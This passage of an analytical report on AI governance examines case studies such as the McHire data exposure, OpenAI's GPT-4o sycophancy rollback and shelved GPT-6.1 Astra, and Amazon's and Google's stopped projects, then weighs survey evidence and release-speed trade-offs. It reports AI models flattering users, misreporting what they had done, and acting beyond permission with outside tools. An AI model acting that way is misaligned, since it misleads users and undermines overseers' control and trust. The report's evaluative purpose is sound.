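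About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website supplied by Paradox.ai where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined the site after reading complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They report in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) that they typed "123456" as both username and password on a login page for Paradox staff, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. They then lowered the number that identified their own application in a request to the site and saw a stranger's contact details.

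The password alone gave access only to a test restaurant. With the second flaw, anyone who got in could retrieve the data of more than 64 million applicants, according to the researchers. That figure may overstate the number of people, since one person can apply more than once. It seems to come from the record number of the researchers' own test application, about 64,185,742. Paradox said the researchers had viewed only five chats containing applicants' information and that nobody else had used the account. It disabled the password within two hours of their report and confirmed the next evening that the flaws were fully fixed.

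Paradox had much more security assurance than a typical lightweight process provides. In February 2019 it announced that it had passed two demanding audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and it underwent annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. None of these revealed the account. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how it had passed the audits, Paradox said that in 2019 it had not held contractors to the same security standards as its own staff.

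The auditors may not have been able to find the account. A consultant quoted in Communications of the ACM said Paradox created it in 2019, possibly after the audits, while Fox News reported that it was older. The penetration testers had several later chances to find it. Nobody had logged into the account since 2019, so it may have been missing from the list of things to test. That would be a coverage failure, even though the site as a whole was tested regularly.

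Paradox called the problem an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security reported that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox developer, who had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords were still valid.

The public record doesn't show what McDonald's checked before its franchisees used McHire. McDonald's called the flaw an "unacceptable vulnerability" and blamed its supplier, Paradox. If McDonald's had used a form that asked for proof of security, Paradox could truthfully have attached two audit certificates. Questions about bias or accuracy wouldn't have caught the flaw either, because it had nothing to do with the chatbot's answers.

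### Two release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI tests its models far more thoroughly than an ordinary company tests an assistant it buys. Its cases therefore show what an approval gate backed by tests can do, but they are weak evidence about lightweight governance.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had first run standard tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users, and had experts talk to the model. The standard tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

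Nobody had tested the update specifically for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, before launch, although OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had "an entire section" on it.

The user trial was a poor substitute because people often like flattery. OpenAI believes the problem came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Asking more users whether they liked the model would probably have given the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

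Detection failed because the expert testers noticed something odd about the update but did not identify the fault. Some were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI arguably also failed to act on their misgivings, since it released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". But the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

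Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers have doubts about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones. A company that blocked all of these would stop more than three sound updates for each faulty one. It would do better to delay each update for a few days and test for the specific problem the testers suspect. For example, testers could show the model 50 bad business plans and count how often it praised them.

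OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a withdrawal on Monday that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version. Whether the withdrawal counts as a late catch depends on how much harm had already occurred. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health but gives no measurements.

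The company made a different decision in September 2026. It confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news. In its report, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, described two areas in which the model did worse than its predecessor:

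- It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.
- It pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up something valuable when it shelved a new model after internal safety tests, because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the bar is "extremely high" for models the company ships to users, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

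This is the clearest catch of the seven, because OpenAI tested the model it intended to release, found specific faults and cancelled the launch over them. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and nobody can know what harm the model would have done. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

OpenAI's rules had changed between the two decisions. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, the company wrote that it had mostly used tests of deception to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat deception and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches. Less than 17 months later, deception was one of the reasons it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new rule may have helped, but by then reports of AI agents misbehaving had also put the whole industry under pressure. The stakes were higher too, because a deceptive model that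 works without supervision can do more damage than a flattering chatbot.

The results were also easier to act on. A test showing that the new version is less honest than the old one is harder for a manager to dismiss than a vague feeling that the model is slightly off. The retailer could use this method on a small scale by asking its assistant the same refund questions before and after each update and comparing the errors.

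### Projects that Amazon and Google stopped

Amazon's recruiting model is a less certain example of controls catching a failure. Dastin (2018) describes the case in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. In 2014 an Amazon team began building software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The software learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

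The engineers made the software neutral to those terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Its own specialists had detected the fault. Dastin describes no formal approval gate or checklist, though there may have been one that the sources didn't mention.

It is unclear how much the bias contributed to Amazon's decision to stop the project. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, its results were almost random, and Dastin's sources said that executives had lost hope for it. A tool that discriminated against women but was otherwise good at finding engineers might have survived. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations while searching for candidates but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates".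 If the recommendations had any influence, some women may have lost opportunities before the project ended.

At Google's cloud business, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed potential deals. It voted unanimously against an AI credit-scoring project, according to Claims Journal (2021), although the business saw a market that could be worth billions of dollars a year. The committee objected that the system would have to learn from past data and could repeat past discrimination. It had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and now decided to turn down all deals on creditworthiness until someone had resolved the problem. Google also blocked new features for reading emotions from faces because it feared cultural insensitivity, Biometric Update reported.

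Of the seven cases, this is the closest to a lightweight approval gate that worked. The committee seems to have judged the idea rather than test results, and it had enough power to refuse valuable business. We can't tell whether it prevented a failure, since a carefully built system might have treated applicants more fairly than the lender's existing methods. A committee like this can object to a risk visible in a proposal, such as learning from biased data, but reviewing a proposal would not reveal that the finished chatbot gives the wrong refund period.

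### Few public catches at ordinary companies

For companies less sophisticated in AI than Amazon, Google and OpenAI, most public accounts of controls catching problems are anecdotes. Relyance AI, which sells governance software, describes a "leading bank" that used monitoring to find and fix problems before its models went live. *Why AI Governance Can't Be an Afterthought*, a blog post from aictrlnet, begins with a Fortune 500 company that cancelled an accurate, fast AI system three weeks before launch. Neither source names the company, so readers can't check what the fault was or whether it would have caused harm.

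An Australian lender's weekly monitoring picked up unexpected credit scores. This example is more credible because a regulator collected it, but the monitoring took place after release and was not an approval gate. A governance pilot discovered that alerts were going to an unread inbox. That is closer to what a checklist is supposed to do, though the checklist's own designer reported it.

Failures that controls catch rarely become public, so ordinary companies may stop many more than the documented cases show. But very little public evidence supports claims about how often lightweight governance prevents harm.

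### The cases side by side

The table separates what the record shows from what it leaves open. "Not known" does not mean that the control was absent.

| Case | Listed in an inventory? | Passed an approval gate? | Relevant checklist item or test? | How the fault came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Not known | Not known | Not known | A customer complained | C$650.88 in damages to one customer |
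| Deloitte's report | Not known | Yes for code analysis, not known for citations | Yes, staff had to check AI output against sources | An academic and a journalist | Partial refund, corrected report |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot | Not known | Not known at McDonald's; its supplier passed two audits | Yes, annual penetration tests at the supplier | Outside researchers | Over 64 million records within reach, five chats viewed |
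| GPT-4o update | Not known | Yes | A written rule against flattery, but no launch test | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | Not measured |
| Amazon's recruiting model | Not known | Not known | Not known | Amazon's own specialists | Not known; recruiters saw its recommendations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | No, OpenAI cancelled the release | Yes, tests of honesty and of staying within permission | OpenAI's tests | None known |
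| Google's credit-scoring project | Not known | No, the committee refused | The committee considered discrimination | Discussion of the proposal | None known |

The first column contains no information, but a missing entry for the whole system probably wasn't the main problem in most of these cases. Air Canada almost certainly knew about the chatbot on its own website, and OpenAI obviously knew about its own models. Where coverage may have failed, a last-minute use of AI to format citations and a single test account went unreviewed. Both were smaller than an AI system, so an inventory with one line for "ChatGPT" or "McHire" would not have included them.

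Outsiders found the fault in three of the four cases that the controls missed, though faults that companies find themselves are less likely to become public.

The sample does show how ordinary some of the faults were. Three of the four missed failures were accuracy or security errors that a simple test could have found:

- **Air Canada:** ask the chatbot whether a customer can apply after travelling, and compare the answer with the policy page.
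- **Deloitte:** look up each cited work in a library catalogue, and each quotation in the judgment.
- **McDonald's:** try common default passwords on every login page, then change a record number and see whether a stranger's data appears.

None of these tests requires an expert in AI. Checking 150 references at two minutes each takes five hours, and checking only a sample would still help. If one reference in 20 is invented, a reviewer who looks up 30 at random has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one fake, which would justify checking the rest.

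According to the National Law Review's *AI Governance Programs Provide a Competitive Advantage* (2025), Mary Carmichael similarly concluded in a post for ISACA that most of the problems in the top AI incidents of 2025 were predictable and avoidable. ISACA sells training in this field, and the law firm that summarised the post recommends governance programmes, so both have an interest in that conclusion. It is also easier to think of the right question after an incident. Air Canada's bereavement rule was one of many that a customer might ask about. If the airline had 300 such rules and tested three wordings of each, checking the 900 answers would take 15 hours at a minute each. That is little work for a large airline, but much more than checking the answer to a single obvious question.

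This objection applies less to the McDonald's case, because trying default passwords is a standard security test that requires no foresight about AI. It applies most to the GPT-4o case. OpenAI had the staff and tools to measure flattery and had discussed the risk internally, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

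## Whether companies with more governance have fewer incidents

Individual cases can show how a control failed, but finding out whether companies with more governance have fewer failures requires comparing many companies, and the data for doing so are poor. PwC sells advice on preventing AI incidents, yet its *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* says "little data exists" on how often they happen or what they cost. The main sources are a database of public incidents, a yearly study of companies that have had data breaches, and surveys of executives.

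### What 480 public incidents show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of oversight in public accounts of AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release. They then removed deliberate misuse and misinformation, leaving 568, and then scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480.

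The researchers used automated text analysis to look for evidence that organisations had followed parts of the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data protection law. Words about recalls or shutdowns, for example, counted as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system. For 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly in reaction to harm that had already happened.

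Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Organisations counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 21 of the 24 incidents they detected themselves (87.5%), compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

Mumtaz and colleagues think monitoring may contribute directly to better compliance, but they warn that 24 cases is a small number and that organisations with monitoring may be better governed in other ways. The data also have problems.

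Press reports rarely mention internal controls. A journalist who writes about a misleading chatbot usually doesn't know whether the company was checking the chatbot's answers, so the 77.1% partly measures what journalists wrote. The researchers found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, probably in large part because companies seldom publish these documents. A low score doesn't mean an organisation broke the AI Act, since the Act's obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

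The 5% is probably too low as well, because incidents that companies fix quietly never enter the database. Suppose companies find 400 failures and outsiders find another 400. If 5% of the first group and 95% of the second become public, the database will contain 20 failures that companies found and 380 that outsiders found. Companies would seem to detect only 5% of failures when they detect half.

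The 17-fold difference is also partly built into the scoring, because the researchers scored monitoring partly from how each incident came to light. Internally detected incidents would naturally score higher. The gap is much smaller for NIST's framework, where the score also draws on evidence of repairs, disclosure and withdrawal. Under that framework, 95.8% of the internally detected incidents showed at least moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the rest.

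Even perfect scoring could not show that monitoring prevents incidents. All 480 cases are incidents, so the data contain no companies that avoided one.

### A study of companies that were all breached

The best-known figures on AI governance and security have the same gap. They come from a yearly report on data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute does the research and IBM pays. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*, a detailed article on the results, notes that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. It gives these figures:

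- 68% of the organisations had no AI governance policy in place. About half of these were still writing one.
- 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, such as limits based on a person's role.
- 43% had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% in the previous year's sample.

The first figure may suggest that a policy would have prevented many breaches. To find out, one would need to know how common policies are among companies that were not breached:

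| | Breached | Not breached |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy in place | 193 | Not known |
| No finished AI policy | 409 | Not known |

Suppose one company in ten was breached. There would then be 5,418 unbreached companies to compare with the 602 breached ones in the study. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on the missing data for the unbreached companies.

| Unbreached companies with a policy | Breach rate with a policy | Breach rate without one |
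|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| 32% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 13.1% |

IBM's 68% therefore doesn't show whether companies with policies suffer more breaches, fewer breaches or the same number. ISACA's poll, in which 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, can't provide the missing comparison because it surveyed different people, used a different question and probably included some breached companies.

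The study allows a rough comparison for access controls, because most of the 602 companies had a breach that did not involve their AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* reports that 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. Only 8% of the companies with an AI-related breach had proper access controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 4% of the companies with access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without.

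They probably didn't measure quite the same thing. Someone whose AI has just been breached is unlikely to call its access controls "proper", while someone at another company may count even weak ones, so the real difference is probably smaller. But this result is still more informative than the policy figure, because it compares companies that had the problem with companies that did not.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimates how much various measures reduce the cost of a breach. The average breach cost $4.44 million. Costs were about $147,000 below average at companies with AI governance policies, $192,000 below at those with AI governance technology, and $190,000 below at those with identity and access management. These figures measure the cost of a breach, not its likelihood, and the sample doesn't allow margins of error, so the differences between them may not be real.

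Companies with quantum security tools, another item on the same list, had costs about $197,000 below average, a bigger difference than for companies with AI policies. These tools mainly protect against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and no such computer caused the breaches in the study. The tools might have had side benefits, such as making a company check where it uses encryption, but more likely the companies that buy them are also careful about ordinary security. The same may be true of companies with AI policies, which is a reason to doubt that the policies themselves lowered costs.

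The savings also add up to an implausible total. The report lists 21 measures associated with lower costs, and together they would supposedly save almost $3.8 million, about 85% of the cost of an average breach. The researchers examined each measure in isolation, so they probably counted savings from the same good security work under several measures.

### Surveys that compare companies

Some surveys include companies with different levels of governance and different amounts of harm. Consultancies and technology companies that sell services or software for governing AI ran the largest of these surveys.

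The Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) surveyed 1,502 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They reported which types of AI incident their company had experienced in the past two years, what these had cost, and how severe the damage was on a scale from 1 (minimal) to 7 (a threat to the company's existence). Infosys, an IT services company, also used its own standards for responsible AI to score each company. These standards cover safeguards such as testing and access controls, but also the environmental impact of AI.

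| Group | Share of companies | Incident cost per AI project | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2% | $10,700 | 3.9 |
| Followers | 15% | $17,600 | 4.0 |
| Beginners | 83% | $17,600 | 4.7 |

Infosys highlights that the leaders had 39% lower costs and 18% lower severity. But there were only 25 leaders, so a few unusual companies could account for the cost difference. Costs and severity also didn't fall steadily as governance improved. Followers had much better governance than beginners by Infosys's standards but the same costs, and leaders had lower costs than followers but almost the same severity.

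The cost figure is an average per project, so it can also fall without any reduction in harm. Suppose two companies each lost $800,000, about the survey average, but one had 75 AI projects and the other had 45. Their costs per project would be about $10,700 and $17,800, so the first company would appear to be doing 40% better even though both lost the same amount.

In the same survey, however, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, and companies with higher scores tended to report more types of incident. Infosys suggests that larger teams oversee more projects and notice more problems. This is plausible, but the lower losses reported by companies with good governance may also have a cause other than governance.

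In the summer of 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies of similar size. Those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings (EY, 2025). Neither outcome measures incidents, and the monitoring may not have caused the improvements, since profitable companies can more easily afford it.

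EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* states that companies with oversight committees and real-time monitoring see "far fewer risks". But the figure it gives is for a different practice, defining principles for responsible AI. Companies that had done so had experienced 30% fewer risks than those that hadn't. This is one of the few published figures that support having a policy document, but it seems to count kinds of risk, not individual failures, and one of the most common kinds was harm to the company's sustainability goals. The article also reports that companies with AI losses above $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less.

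EY put the average loss at $4.4 million, more than five times the figure from Infosys, although both surveys covered companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Infosys left out fines, damage to reputation and the cost of data breaches, which may explain much of the gap. If the definition of a loss can change the average fivefold, a 39% difference between two groups could easily come from how respondents interpreted the question.

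The most relevant comparison comes from a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives that IBM ran with Oxford Economics from January to April 2026. IBM (2026) reported that organisations that build control directly into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, while those that rely on "manual governance" faced a rising risk as they used more AI. The manual governance group probably includes companies with ordinary committees and forms. ESG Dive explains the term as human approval of every AI output, but IBM's press release doesn't define it that way, and few companies could approve every output of hundreds of agents.

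IBM judged companies with built-in control on their paperwork as well as their software. In *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value scored governance on seven features. Some are technical, such as access controls, monitoring and ways to override or reverse an agent's actions. Others are part of lightweight governance: a named owner, a risk assessment before deployment and a formal governance framework. The survey therefore can't show which of the seven matters. For its top group, IBM also required good financial management and the ability to move work between cloud providers.

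IBM also reports that organisations with built-in controls used 16 times as many AI agents as those with manual governance. If the 25% refers to total incidents and compares the same two groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Built-in controls alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The groups probably use agents for different work, or count different things as agents.

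### What else could explain the differences

Well-run companies may have both better governance and fewer incidents, without one causing the other. Suppose 100 well-run companies have two incidents each per year, and 100 badly run ones have six. Suppose also that having an AI policy has no effect on incidents, but 80 of the well-run companies have one, compared with 20 of the badly run ones. Companies with a policy will then average 2.8 incidents per year, and those without one 5.2. The policy would appear to cut incidents by 46%, more than any of the surveys found.

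Monitoring can hide the benefit of governance, because companies that look for incidents find more of them. A company that has 100 failures and notices 20% of them records 20. If better controls cut its failures to 50 but better monitoring lets it notice 60%, it records 30. This may be why companies with high scores in the Infosys survey reported more types of incident.

IBM's survey could have the opposite bias. It counted an unintended or harmful event as an incident only if a person had to correct it. If software blocks an agent from deleting a file, nobody may have to correct anything, so the company might not report an incident, but it probably would if a manager noticed the same mistake and reversed it. Some of the 25% may therefore reflect whether software or a person dealt with the problem, rather than how often agents went wrong.

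Incidents can also lead to governance. A company may start writing an AI policy after an expensive breach, and a survey a few months later will record it as a breached company with a policy in progress. In Ponemon's samples, the share of companies still developing a policy rose from 22% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. Some of these companies may have started because of a breach, which would make governance look less effective than it is.

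Many executives may also not know whether the controls they report are in place or suit the risk. EY asked its respondents to match controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got all five right. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%, and chief executives did worse, at 6%.

The incident counts look just as doubtful. IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 agent incidents in a year. They had about 1,200 agents at the time of the survey, based on their forecast of 1,661 by 2027, a 38% increase. IBM writes that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day, 54 incidents would be about one per 800,000 decisions. It is hard to believe that people had to correct agents so rarely. The respondents probably counted only the incidents that reached them, and 70% of them said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

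People who are proud of their governance may also remember fewer failures. *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes an early 2023 survey in which Ohio State University researchers emailed officials in charge of data governance. The 75 people who replied were mostly from large companies, and none said that their company got no value from managing AI responsibly. They may have been right, but few people would call their own work worthless. The survey did not measure incidents.

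### The missing before-and-after study

A better study would follow the same companies over time and compare those that adopt a control with similar ones that don't. Suppose incidents fall from ten a year to six at companies that introduce access limits, and from ten to eight at comparable companies that don't. The best estimate of the effect is a reduction of two incidents a year, not four, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. This design removes the effect of stable differences between the groups, such as better managers in one group throughout. The estimate can still be wrong if companies introduce access limits at the same time as other improvements.

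Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI governance and incidents in companies, though one may exist. Companies would need to count incidents the same way before and after the change, and few have the records to do this. The inconsistent definitions that Sidhu and colleagues describe would also make it hard to combine records from several companies. Insurance claims or reports to regulators might be more comparable, but they leave out most small failures.

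### Policies, access limits and monitoring

None of these studies shows that having an AI policy reduces the number of serious failures, or that policies are useless. A policy may lead a company to introduce access limits, and a survey that treats the two as separate measures would miss this effect.

The evidence for access limits is somewhat better. The difference in AI-related breaches within Ponemon's sample is large, even if hindsight exaggerates it. Apart from any survey, there is also reason to expect access limits to help, because they don't depend on everyone who configures an AI system following a policy. If the retailer's refund assistant has no access to the payment database, it can't reveal customers' payment details, even if nobody has read the policy that forbids using them.

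The evidence on monitoring is mixed. The 17-fold difference is too unreliable to use, and the EY figures concern revenue and savings. Monitoring mostly finds failures after they start, so it should make incidents shorter and cheaper, though the number recorded may rise. A company that judges monitoring by that number might abandon it just when it starts to work.

Access limits and monitoring also address different faults. Keeping the assistant out of the payment database doesn't stop it from giving customers wrong advice on sale goods. To catch such errors, the retailer would have to check a random sample of the assistant's answers every week.

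## How governance and release speed affect each other

Every review delays a release, if only by an afternoon. A short delay may be worth it to catch faults, but a long one can make releases riskier because teams that expect to wait change what they submit.

### Why waiting can raise the risk

If the retailer's legal department must approve every change to the refund assistant, and approval takes a month, the customer-service team will probably save up its changes and submit them together. The team makes about five small changes a week, such as a new greeting or a clearer sentence about gift cards, so submitting each one separately would mean filing about 20 forms a month.

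Large releases fail more often partly because they contain more changes, any of which could be faulty. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, about 10% of five-change releases will contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 33% of 20-change releases (1 − 0.98²⁰). Bundling does not by itself create more faults, since 20 changes contain 0.4 serious faults on average whether the team releases them all at once or five at a time.

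Faults are harder to find and undo when a release bundles many changes. A reviewer with 20 changes to read has less time for each. If customers complain after the release, the team has 20 possible causes to check instead of five. It can stop the harm by going back to the previous version, but if only one change was faulty, that also removes 19 good ones, including any that fixed earlier errors.

Slow approval also delays corrections. If the assistant is wrongly telling shoppers that they can return sale goods, and the fix needs the same month-long approval, shoppers will keep getting the wrong answer during a review meant to prevent such errors.

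### DORA's evidence on outside approval

The best-known research on this comes from DORA, a Google Cloud programme that surveys people who work in software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) asked respondents how their organisation approves software changes and how well it delivers them. It grouped respondents, from "low" to "elite" performers, by four measures: how often their organisation releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the organisation restores service after a failure, and its *change failure rate*, the share of changes that cause an incident or need urgent repair.

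Staff at organisations that required a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but the data supported the bundling explanation, in which more approvals lead to slower delivery, larger and less frequent releases, and more failures.

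The 2.6 figure is less striking than it looks because two of the four measures are about speed, and a step that takes time will slow delivery. The result on failed changes matters more for safety, but a survey like this can't settle it. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so many of them probably knew DevOps, an approach to software that favours frequent, automated releases, and had little patience with approval boards. Each person also answered only once, and DORA itself writes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which could make a helpful board look useless.

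The evidence on bundle size is somewhat stronger, because the FCA's data from financial firms also linked smaller, more frequent releases with success.

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review and automated tests. Peer review during development keeps the rule that nobody approves their own work. Software then tests the change and monitors it after release. DORA's current guidance retains a smaller role for the board, which coordinates teams and advises on decisions such as whether an earlier launch is worth the risk. Teams should flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The ordinary process should also be fast enough to use in an emergency, which would prevent delays like the one to the refund fix.

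This works only if a company has good tests, and many companies in the 2019 survey lacked them. Of the elite performers, 58% had automated acceptance tests, compared with 28% of low performers. These tests check that software does what its users need. Only 31% of elite performers had automated security tests.

DORA's findings also leave out many of the failures that matter most in AI. A model that ranks job applicants can be deployed without errors and respond in half a second, yet rank women unfairly low for years. Its release still counts as a successful change because nobody has to repair it urgently. The 2019 survey therefore doesn't show whether an outside reviewer would catch discrimination, misuse of personal data or wrong advice, though one may well catch more of these failures than a colleague on the same team.

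The retailer could still use the method by having software run its test of 200 refund questions before every change and block the release if too many answers are wrong.

### How a queue forms

Most of the delay in a busy review process is waiting, not reading. Take an AI committee that can handle ten reviews a week on average. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision:

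Average time in weeks = 1 ÷ (10 − requests per week)

| Requests per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The review takes half a working day on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. A queue forms even when average demand is below the committee's capacity of ten reviews a week, because requests arrive unevenly. If 14 arrive one week and five the next, the committee falls behind in the first week, and it can't catch up by using idle hours from an earlier quiet week. If 12 arrived every week, the backlog would grow by two a week and pass 100 within a year.

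The wait for a decision rises steeply as the committee nears full capacity. A 19% increase in requests, from 8 a week to 9.5, quadruples it. If the committee with 9.5 requests finds time for one more review a week, the average wait falls from two weeks to about three working days. A finance director might see a committee that is busy 95% of the time as efficient and overlook how much a little slack would shorten the wait.

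The formula assumes one queue, served in order of arrival, and a particular pattern of random review times. A real committee will differ. For example, one that meets monthly adds about two weeks to the average wait before it reads anything. But in most queues with random arrivals, waits rise steeply near capacity.

### What risk tiers do to the queue

Risk tiers shorten the committee's queue by sending simple requests to self-service. If five of the 9.5 weekly requests go there, the committee has 4.5 left, and these will be the harder ones. Even if they take 50% longer to review than the old average, which cuts the committee's capacity to 6.7 reviews a week, the committee can decide in just under half a week instead of two weeks.

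The time saved depends on putting systems in the right tier. Sending a grammar checker to the committee wastes half a day and delays every request behind it. A lending model placed in the self-service tier gets no review. At five self-service requests a week, a company handles 260 a year. If 4% of them belong in a higher tier, about ten risky systems go live each year without review.

Long queues probably make such errors more common, because the tier depends on the sponsor's own answers and a sponsor who faces a two-week wait has a reason to describe a system as harmless. The committee could check a random tenth of the self-service requests. That would take one review every two weeks and have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of the ten misplaced systems in a year. Sponsors might also answer more carefully if they knew about the checks.

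### AI coding tools add to the load

AI tools now help developers write code much faster, but the code still has to be checked. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, and 90% used AI at work. People who used and trusted AI more reported higher *throughput*, meaning that more changes reached users, and sooner. They also reported more *instability*, meaning more releases that needed urgent repair or unplanned follow-up work.

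The year before, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. Teams seem to have since learned to release software faster with AI, but not yet to make those releases reliable.

DORA looked for signs that the extra failures matter less when a team can release repairs quickly, and found none. Instability was linked to worse products and more burnout, and AI adoption did not weaken either link. DORA suspects that AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review. Consistent with this, the link between AI and better products was stronger in teams that worked in small batches. DORA points out that these are comparisons between survey respondents, not proven effects of AI.

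DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend checking AI output a "verification tax". It argues that testing and change approval must grow with the volume of code. In its hypothetical example, a developer works faster, but the extra output piles up waiting for a manual security review, the same queue shown in the table above.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has tried to measure the pile. Its data come from companies' development tools instead of surveys, and covered over 10,000 developers in 2025 and 22,000 in 2026. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which includes the newer data, gives these changes associated with AI:

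| Measure | 2025 data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +243% |

The two columns cover different sets of developers, so they don't show a trend within the same companies.

A 441% increase means reviews took more than five times as long, but the workload need not have grown that much. In the committee example, a 20% rise in requests, from 8 to 9.6 a week, would have the same effect. Larger pull requests also take longer to read, so reviewers can handle fewer of them just as demand rises.

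Incidents per pull request more than tripled, while the size of a pull request rose by only half. Unless risk grows much faster than size, bundling more changes into each pull request can't explain most of that increase. Inadequate review might be part of the reason. Faros found that 31% more pull requests went through with no review. If Faros counted unreviewed pull requests per developer, about half of that 31% increase reflects the larger number of pull requests, and the unreviewed share rose by about 13%.

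DORA concludes that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones, but Faros found no evidence that strong engineering before AI protected companies from the fall in quality. Faros's data have the advantage of not depending on people judging their own work. However, its customers may not be typical, and other changes at those companies, such as layoffs or new products, could also have caused incidents. Both organisations have commercial interests, since Google, which runs DORA, offers AI coding tools, and Faros benefits if managers feel they can't see what AI is doing to their teams.

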